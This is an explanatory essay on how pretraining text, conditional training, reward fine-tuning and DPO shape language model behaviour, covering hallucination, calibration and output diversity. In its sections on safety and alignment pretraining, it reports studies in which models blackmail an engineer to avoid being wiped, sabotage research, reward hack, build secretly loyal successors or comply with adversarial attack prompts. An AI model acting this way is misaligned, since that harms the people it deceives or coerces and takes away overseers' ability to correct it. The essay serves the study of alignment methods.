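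Models still invented facts in 2025, even after extensive post-training. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They suggest telling the model that a wrong answer loses, say, 9 points and "I don't know" loses none, so that answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 90% sure. A tuned model may therefore guess for a different reason from a base model, and adding a reward isn't enough to stop it.

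### Asking for a careful author

A user can make the correct answer more likely by conditioning the model with a prompt. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 texts about health come from careful medical writers, and only 5 of those 100 contain the error. If the prompt leads a perfect model to assign a probability of nearly 100% to continuing one of these 100 texts, its error rate falls from 60% to about 5%. If that probability is only 50%, the error rate still falls to about 36%, which makes the correct answer the most likely one.

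When Lin, Hilton and Evans gave the largest GPT-3 a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the share of true answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%. With a prompt that encouraged the opposite, it fell to 12.5%. The model could therefore distinguish truthful from untruthful answers to some extent. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4% with the first prompt, so that prompt mostly replaced false answers with uninformative ones.

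Conditioning can only pick out a kind of text that the model can distinguish from other text. A page that claims to give an expert's view may come from an expert or from someone selling a miracle cure, and a good text model will allow for both. The comment in the Codex experiment may have had little effect for a similar reason. Programmers rarely write a comment asking for correct code despite earlier bugs, so the corpus contains little evidence about what code follows such a comment. Three correct solutions are much better evidence of a careful programmer, but a user whose code is buggy may not have any.

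The right kind of text also has to exist. If all 1,000 texts repeated the error, no prompt could select a correct one. Whether a model can outdo every author it has read is a separate question. Prompting for a careful author may even make the model invent more facts. Careful biographers look up birthdays, so a prompt that resembles a careful biography makes a specific date more likely, whether or not the model knows the right one. A writer who admitted not knowing the date would be more helpful, but people seldom publish such admissions.

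A developer could make careful text easier to elicit by labelling the training data by quality and then conditioning the model on the best label, as the Codex paper suggests for code. But a person or an automatic check would first have to recognise the subtle bugs that the original programmers missed.

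## Can changing the training text make aligned behaviour likely?

A developer can change how a likelihood-trained model behaves by changing its training text, without changing the loss. The crudest method is to delete text that people wouldn't want the model to write. Developers can also keep that text and label it, or have another language model rewrite it. More recently, several teams have added large numbers of new documents about how AI systems behave.

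### Tagging sentences as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared ordinary likelihood training with five ways of using feedback during pretraining. All five need a function $R$ that scores each sentence, or each line of code. To discourage offensive language, they scored text with a toxicity classifier. They used a detector that combines matching rules with a model that recognises names for personal information such as phone numbers, and a program that counts violations of Python's style guide for Python code.

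| Objective | Change to ordinary likelihood training |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drop documents whose average score is below a threshold |
| Conditional training | Keep all the text, but put a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence |
| Unlikelihood training | In low-scoring sentences, lower the probability of the actual tokens |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiply each sentence's log-likelihood by $\exp(R/\beta)$, so that better sentences count for more |
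| Advantage-weighted regression | Weight each token by how far the sentence's score exceeds the score the model predicted at that point |

Conditional training worked best overall. The developer scores every sentence in the corpus and puts a tag before it, "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. The model trains on the tagged text with the usual loss and learns what kind of sentence follows each tag. To use the model, the developer starts its input with the good tag. A prompt that suggests a careful author works the same way, but in conditional training the developer has made sure the corpus contains the cue.

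For a single sentence $x$, Bayes' rule gives what a perfect model would write after the good tag:

$$p(x\mid\text{good})=\frac{p(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

The score alone decides the tag, so $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ is 1 for sentences that reach the threshold and 0 for the rest. The model would write only sentences that pass, in the same proportions as people do.

How often the model repeats errors then depends on how accurate the scorer is. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 health texts repeat a popular error. If each text is treated as a single passage, and the scorer passes 90% of the correct texts and 20% of the wrong ones, 360 correct texts and 120 wrong ones get the good tag. A model that predicted these texts perfectly would make the error 25% of the time after that tag, down from 60%. A better scorer would lower that rate further.

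Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The average toxicity score of the model's samples was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering also did well and produced the cleanest code style, but it reduced general capability the most on two of the three tasks. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary training on tests of language understanding, though not on writing correct programs. The model can learn grammar and facts from a bad sentence without being likely to write a similar one after the good tag.

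Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke bad output, in ten rounds, each building on the most successful prompts so far. The conditionally trained models did much better than ordinary ones, but their scores kept getting worse through the tenth round without levelling off.

Feedback from the beginning worked better than feedback at the end. When the team trained a model normally on 90% of the text and used feedback only for the rest, its score for leaking personal information was 0.0023. Switching halfway gave 0.0018, and conditional training throughout gave 0.0013. The team also tried reinforcement learning, the method most developers use, but left it out of the comparison because they couldn't get competitive results. They used the same scorers to tag the text and grade the samples, so the tests couldn't detect anything those scorers miss.

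### Rewriting the worst of the web

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. If so, the effects of safety training done only at the end may not last.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They had a GPT-4 model rate a sample of web pages for harm from 0 to 5, and used classifiers to rate the rest. Llama-3.1-8B then rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained their sensitive content. In one example, the page for a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened.

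The team turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. They also inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning tag.

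The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Before any assistant training, it was 44% for a standard base model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Ordinary safety tuning then brought both down to low levels. The difference came back when the team fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety:

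| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Removing all unsafe content from the training text made the model slightly easier to attack. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The warning tags also had to be added early in training. When the team introduced them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded.

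These are good results for such a small model, since all the versions had nearly the same safety tuning. The data show only that the model complied less often, though Maini and colleagues suggest that the moral lessons lead it to internalise principles. They found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase.

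### Stories about AI systems

Text about AI may influence a model more directly than other text. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model predicts what an AI would do, based partly on science fiction and on research about systems that deceive their developers. If it learns from these that AIs misbehave, it may misbehave when it writes as one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

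*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the idea by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model's corpus was unfiltered. The second's was filtered using a list of blocked terms, which removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two corpora were unfiltered but also contained about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film summaries, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in one of these corpora and the aligned action in the other.

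To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered scenarios similar to those, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Claude based the other 1,503 questions on a textbook, and the team generated no documents for them.

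The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples had a large effect, and it was nearly as large on questions that had no matching documents. The evidence that misaligned examples do harm is much weaker. The results average over both orders of the two answers, so a model that guessed or always picked the first answer would score 50%. The scores on the article questions, 45% and 51%, are both close to that, so thousands of documents per question in which an AI misbehaves didn't give the model a clear preference for misbehaving. On the textbook questions, those documents made no difference. The filtered model is better evidence for self-fulfilling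 misalignment, because removing ordinary discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 14 to 18 points.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training: supervised fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The added text still made a difference after this training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model now chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with aligned examples did so 9% of the time.

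Oddly, after the assistant training, the model that had read extra misaligned examples did better than the unfiltered one, though not as well as the one that had read aligned examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. This would fit Maini and colleagues' result that a model trained only on safe pages was easier to attack. However, some models that received the misaligned documents late in training stayed more misaligned after the assistant training.

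Aligned documents also worked when they were added only in the last 1% of base training. In one comparison, after assistant training, a model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, while a model that got about a tenth as many, all in that last 1%, chose it 15.2% of the time. Adding the documents late makes the method much cheaper, because a developer can apply it to an existing base model.

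The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the aligned documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they came late. The largest drops, of 11 points each, were on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning. The team trained each model only once, so some of the decline may be chance.

### Situations that no document describes

In these tests, a model picks between two written actions, which shows what it predicts an AI assistant would do. It could still act differently over a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and their models are too weak for long tasks with tools. They warn against treating the results as evidence that alignment pretraining alone makes a system safe.

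Critics on AI safety forums make a stronger objection, that such text doesn't affect behaviour in situations it never covers. The results on the textbook questions are partial evidence against this, since no documents matched those questions. But Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so a model could do well on both by learning to recognise the option that sounds more responsible.

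OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a harder test. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, and trained it on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, either all aligned or all misaligned. They then trained it to reason, partly with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, without any safety training.

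On the two-option questions, the models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. In conversation tests, models trained on either kind of document did as well as or better than a model trained without them, and on most tests the two kinds worked about equally well. The model trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark that measures concern for human well-being, but worse on a blackmail test. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly from those of a model trained without the documents.

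If the documents worked by showing the model what kind of character an AI has, those about aligned AIs and those about misaligned AIs should have had opposite effects. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may instead have made alignment more salient to the model, however the stories ended. It also suggests that such documents might make a model better at recognising when it is being tested. The dataset's creators reply that they spent about three days on it, to answer a narrow question. They point to gains on a few of the agentic tests that most resemble the documents, and expect better documents to do more.

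Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe a test in which a model reading a company's email learns that it will soon be wiped and that the man in charge of the wipe is having an affair. The team trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat data. The share of runs in which the model blackmailed the man fell from 65% to 19%.

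Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. This suggests that training text can affect behaviour in situations it doesn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training leaves a gap, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a fictional scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Anthropic's persona selection model would predict something similar, since a different name suggests a different character.

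Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict OpenAI's finding. But they used tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, while OpenAI rewarded only mathematics, coding and other reasoning. The documents' effect may last if later training reinforces it and fade otherwise. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and a blackmail rate of 19% is still high. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

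*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when later training conflicts with midtraining. In its invented world, a model assigns crews to trading runs. One set of midtraining documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that gives runs to the qualified crews that have had the fewest. Another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew.

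The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both policies pick the same crew. On new cases where the policies disagree, a 110-billion-parameter model that had been trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones where the dispatcher violates the charter by picking the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

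This is less surprising than it looks, because the other 98% of the examples contain no information about which policy is right. Suppose an ideal learner starts out 90% sure that it should follow the charter. It expects a charter-follower to make the cheap choice in a conflicting case 10% of the time, and a profit-seeker to make it 90% of the time. One example of the cheap choice in such a case would bring the learner to even odds, and a second would make it 90% sure that it should seek profit. In the same way, the later examples were evidence against the default that the model had learned in midtraining.

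Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested the other two. The large model followed those two 53% of the time if its midtraining had included documents about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. In a second invented setting, a new version of Python, fine-tuning made the models worse at the rules it didn't demonstrate.

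So the forum objection is too strong, but descriptions of good behaviour had a much weaker effect than demonstrations. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition. Baines and colleagues followed published methods, and they expect that the leading companies have better ones.

### Where the intent comes from

Like SFT, conditional training and training on the synthetic documents narrowly meet the condition of no signal, because the loss never depends on a grade of the model's own output. Conditional training does grade sentences by tagging them good or bad, but those sentences were already in the corpus.

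People's wishes affect training through the data instead. Korbak and colleagues used a toxicity classifier that had learned from comments labelled for toxicity, and a Python code checker that applies rules programmers agreed on. Maini and colleagues used a GPT-4 model to decide what was harmful and Llama to write the refusals. Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million documents with models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Such models can follow an instruction to write about a well-behaved AI because their developers had already tuned them to do what users ask.

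A developer could produce the documents without tuned models, by having people write them or by giving a base model a careful prompt. But someone would still have to decide what the AI in the story should do. Anthropic's documents depend on a long constitution that describes what the company wants.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how much this kind of judgement can matter by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude had first compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewritten it to fit better. The resulting model misbehaved in about 1% of test runs. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. Both models trained with the same loss on the same kind of conversation, so the difference came from how well the answers expressed what Anthropic wanted.

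Choosing examples by the assistant's action alone reduced misbehaviour much less. In another experiment, the team trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declines to do something unethical, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for declining.

These experiments mostly measure whether a model avoids harm. They don't test whether a base model with better training text would answer an everyday request, such as the one about the moon landing, instead of continuing it. A developer could add examples of answered requests, but then the pretraining corpus would contain the same kind of demonstrations as supervised fine-tuning. Tags and rewrites also apply only to existing text, so they can't correct mistakes that only the model makes, and someone has to look at the model's own writing to catch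 those.

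## What does fine-tuning on a reward add, and what does it remove?

Fine-tuning on a reward trains the model on its own replies, so it can reduce mistakes that no human author makes. But it changes the distribution the model learned from human text, and removes some useful parts of it.

### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

The developer wants replies with a high reward $r(x,y)$ from a model $q$ that stays close to the model it started from, $q_{\text{ref}}$. The usual objective subtracts a KL penalty, with $\beta$ setting its size:

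$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The best possible model under this objective multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,q_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats, is short. Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

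$$J(q)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $q$ equals $q^*$.

Suppose the starting model has three possible replies to a request:

| Reply | Reward | Starting probability | Solution at β = 1 | Solution at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
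| Passable | 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Good | 3 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

At $\beta=1$, the unhelpful reply keeps its weight of 0.70, the passable one gets 0.25 × $e$ ≈ 0.68, and the good one gets 0.05 × $e^3$ ≈ 1.00. Dividing by their sum, 2.38, gives the probabilities in the table. The objective is then 0.87, compared with 0.40 for the starting model. A model that always gives the good reply scores almost zero, because the penalty for moving so far from the starting model nearly cancels the reward of 3.

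A reply that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. A reply with a starting probability of one in a million needs a reward about $14\beta$ higher than the others to come up half the time. The training algorithm also has to sample that reply before its reward can have any effect. This supports Lambert's rule of thumb that the base model limits how good the final model can be, and that later training should bring the model up to that limit. He leaves open whether very large amounts of reinforcement learning can also teach new abilities.

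The implicit reward in Razin and colleagues' experiments also comes from this solution. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log(q^*/q_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when we compare two replies. DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of replies, puts this expression into the formula for people's preferences. It aims at the same solution without generating new replies. Lambert estimates that DPO gets at least 80% of the final performance.

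### The reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the solution as an application of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, which gives the probability of each reply before we know anything about its quality. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior.

The good tag in conditional training worked the same way, except that each sentence either passed or failed. A developer who only wants to prevent swearing could likewise multiply the probability of each reply by 0 if it contains a swear word and by 1 otherwise, which would leave the relative probabilities of the remaining replies unchanged. With a graded reward, $\beta$ sets how strong the evidence is, and halving it has the same effect as applying the update twice. For example, multiplying the $\beta=1$ column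 of the table by $\exp(r)$ a second time gives the $\beta=0.5$ column.

Without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the reply with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and argue that it would be undesirable even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Someone who asks for a poem ten times probably wants different poems, and the spread of answers also indicates how uncertain the model is.

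They conclude that the method succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises a reward. They argue that reward training without a KL penalty degenerates, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. This seems to go too far, because the target distribution in those methods also has to include what people want. Otherwise, the target would just be the starting model.

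The penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance from where it started. The standard training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), already limits how far the model moves at each step.

Korbak and colleagues say that their account doesn't yet explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The solution predicts this relationship in a simple case. If rewards for the starting model's replies are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average reward rises by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and the divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. The rise in reward is then $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, so doubling it takes four times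 the divergence. However, this result compares finished models with different values of $\beta$, and a model partway through training may not match any of them.

### Covering everything or choosing the best

Likelihood training minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, which averages over what people write, so the model $q$ has to cover all of it. Reward training minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$, which averages over what the model writes. This penalises the model heavily for writing something very unlikely under the target $q^*$, but much less for leaving out some of the good replies.

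Suppose the target gives half its probability to a short answer and half to a detailed one. A model that always gives the short answer has a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, under reward training. Likelihood training on text from the same target would give it an infinite loss, because it assigns the detailed answer a probability of zero. Reward training therefore concentrates a model's output in two ways. The exponential factor favours replies with high rewards, and a network that can't match the target exactly incurs little penalty for omitting some of them.

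The people who supply the reward determine which replies become more likely. In the earlier example, a model repeats a popular error in 60% of its answers. If the reward for the correct answer is 1 higher than the reward for the error, the solution at $\beta=0.25$ gives the correct answer 97% of the time. If the labellers believe the error and reward it instead, the model makes the error 99% of the time.

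### Summaries that people preferred

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) explains why likelihood can be a poor guide even when all the text demonstrates the right task. The loss does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" compares supervised and reward-trained models on summarizing Reddit posts. The supervised models learned to predict summaries that the posters had written themselves. The researchers then trained a reward model on labellers' choices between pairs of summaries, and used it to fine-tune some of the supervised models further. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter reward-trained model to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

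One post came from a 20-year-old who wanted tips for a date at the beach. The supervised model's summary left out that this was his first date and that he was nervous, while the reward-trained model's included both. Overall, the reward-trained models improved most at covering important information. Their summaries were also longer, which accounted for about a third of the gap between reward training and supervised learning at 6.7 billion parameters. After an adjustment for length, labellers still preferred the larger reward-trained model's summaries to those by the people who wrote the posts about 65% of the time.

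The reward-trained models had gone through SFT first, so this is good evidence that the reward stage added something. Random sampling doesn't explain the difference, since all the models always chose the most probable next token. But the reward stage used almost 65,000 human comparisons that the supervised models never had, so part of the gain may come from having more information about what people want, not from the way the training used it.

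### How much did InstructGPT gain from the reward?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT by applying the method to requests from its customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 85% of its comparisons with plain GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples. That prompt was reasonably strong, because two researchers had each spent an hour looking for good ones and the team used the one the reward model scored highest.

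InstructGPT won 73% of the time against a version of GPT-3 that had only gone through SFT, and 85% of the time against plain GPT-3. The formula that reward models use converts these win rates into score differences of 1.0 and 1.7. By this estimate, somewhat more than half of the improvement over plain GPT-3 came from the reward stage, and the rest from SFT. The estimate is rough. The same calculation implies that prompting helped GPT-3 slightly more than SFT did, but OpenAI ranked SFT above prompting in its own comparison.

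Some of the improvement was in reliability. OpenAI published a sample in which GPT-3 was asked what a list in a short program was for and produced four multiple-choice options instead of an answer. But GPT-3 answered that question about half of the time. Training on a reward can remove the responses that don't answer the question without teaching the model anything about the program.

InstructGPT also stuck to its source better on tasks such as summarisation, making up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The results on harmlessness were less clear. When the prompt asked for respectful output, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when asked for toxic output it was much more toxic, because the training had made it better at following instructions, including bad ones.

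### Judging is easier than writing

A developer with human comparisons of replies can train a language model on them directly with DPO, or first fit a reward model and then train the language model on its scores. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why using a reward model should work better. The reward model learns from the same comparisons by maximum likelihood, and scoring new replies adds no human judgements, so this extra step can only lose information. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the two methods lead to the same solution if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards.

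In practice, the results differed. The team trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries in two ways. The first was ordinary DPO on the human comparisons. In the second, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o judged the second method's summaries to be better, and the gap in win rate stayed at 10 to 12 points when the team varied the amount of preference data.

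This design gives likelihood training a fairer test than Stiennon and colleagues' comparison did, because both versions used the same human data, starting model and optimiser. It also let Swamy and colleagues test other explanations, such as that the extra summaries simply made the optimisation easier. In that case, adding more should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference.

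Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They give the example of a maze, where you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to find one you have to know which way to turn at every junction. A simpler rule takes fewer examples to learn. Once the reward model has learned a simple rule for judging, the language model needs to consider only ways of writing that score well under it. With DPO, the language model has to learn how to write directly from the comparisons, so it has many more possibilities to rule out.

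If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. The team had the models write two-word summaries, where writing a good summary is about as hard as recognising one, and the advantage shrank to about 1 point. They also replaced human judgement with a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Judging then requires knowing the reference, and a model that knows it can copy it. With this measure, the extra round of training gave no improvement.

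These results fit the explanation well, although two words also leave little room for improvement of any kind. Razin and colleagues found another difficulty. Their implicit reward models learned to recognise correct routes through a network almost perfectly but couldn't generate any. A language model trained on comparisons evidently doesn't always have to learn to write good answers. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to divide probability among different wordings of the same answer, which could account for some of the gap that Swamy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of writing.

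The experiment compares two ways of using preferences, so it doesn't measure the difference between training on a reward and plain SFT. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to that comparison. They cite several studies in which learning a reward from demonstrations and then training on it worked better than copying the demonstrations. They also cite *SFT memorizes, RL generalizes* (2025), by Chu and colleagues, as evidence from reasoning tasks with images that training on a reward carries over better to unfamiliar cases than SFT does.

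Developers still use both instruction examples and comparisons. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples and 100,000 comparisons, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million of each. Since 2025, much of the growth has been in training on rewards from automatic checks, which mainly improves reasoning. So the differences between a current assistant and its base model come from far more than the reward stage OpenAI tested in 2022.

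### Benchmarks that got worse

InstructGPT's ratings rose, but its scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, fell below GPT-3's. OpenAI calls this an "alignment tax". Raising the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored two of the reading scores.

Mixing in some ordinary likelihood training on the original corpus worked better. It reduced the drop in performance on every benchmark, and labellers liked the resulting model about as much. The model did better than GPT-3 on a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, but still lagged behind it on translation and two reading tests. This suggests that much of the drop came from how OpenAI ran the training and wasn't necessary to meet users' wishes.

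### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Likelihood training pushes a model towards calibration, meaning that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Reward training can undo this even when the reward is accurate.

Suppose that on a group of questions, a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and these probabilities are correct. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the first answer earns 0.7 on average and the second 0.3. At $\beta=0.1$, the solution gives the first answer a probability of 99%. The model now gets 70% of these questions right instead of 58%, but its probabilities no longer reflect that it is wrong on the other 30%.

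OpenAI found that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, and later work helps identify which stage of training is responsible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared a Mistral base model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other with SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO). The study counts answers with the same meaning as one answer, so wording doesn't affect the result. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Base models were well calibrated at every size, even with under a billion parameters. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the DPO model was the worst calibrated, and proposes further fine-tuning to repair it.

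The errors in confidence can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 21.2 percentage points for GPT-4o, and of 25.2 points on medical exam questions for a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with SFT and DPO. Using a pretrained model to adjust the confidence reduced these gaps to 7.0 and 5.4 points. For GPT-4o, the pretrained model was Google's much smaller Gemma-3-12B, so even a weaker base model can help correct a stronger assistant's confidence.

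But tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuned Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size tested, and better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. This held for all three of the study's methods of estimating uncertainty. It is consistent with the formula, in which the outcome depends on what the reward favours and how strongly. A reward that penalises confident mistakes would favour good calibration, unlike one that only counts correct answers.

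### Fewer kinds of answer

Some researchers want to use language models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments, which would require the models to reproduce the differences between people. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether ten models of 7 billion parameters could do this. In one task, 150 simulated people each named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, twice per word.

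A group's answers can vary even when its members have no real differences of opinion. If everyone picks colours at random from the same mix, one person's two answers differ as much as the answers of two different people. When opinions really do differ, each person's answers vary less than the group's. The researchers' measure of this was 15.82 for human participants, and every model scored well below that. Giving each simulated person a different background helped only a little.

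Models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower than comparable models without it. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with how far all the models were from people. In a second task, which asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, the chance that a simulated group held more than one concept was about 8 percentage points lower for models with preference training. Among human participants, that chance was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. The Gemma models were an exception to this pattern, especially when the researchers raised the randomness of the output.

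The study is good evidence about adding preference training to a model that has already gone through SFT. It provides little evidence about base models, because Murthy and colleagues excluded the only one in the set for giving too many invalid answers. Lake and colleagues found that the information missing from tuned replies was mostly unhelpful, but the loss of variety matters more to a researcher simulating a population, who needs the unusual answers too, than to someone who asks a single question.

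### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base Llama-3.1 models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with versions tuned by Meta and versions from different stages of the Tülu 3 recipe. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models were strongly biased toward 7, as people are. The base models also answered 7 most often, but their answers were spread far more evenly. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models' answers.

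Asking for ten numbers at once made the tuned models look more random than they were. Some of the larger ones produced each number about equally often, but they did so by avoiding repeats. The tuned models' sequences most often had no repeats, while a truly random sequence of this kind typically has three, as the base models' sequences did.

Predictability has a cost when someone can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. In a second game, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the likeliest. The scores below are wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the larger models:

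| Version of Llama-3.1-70B | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
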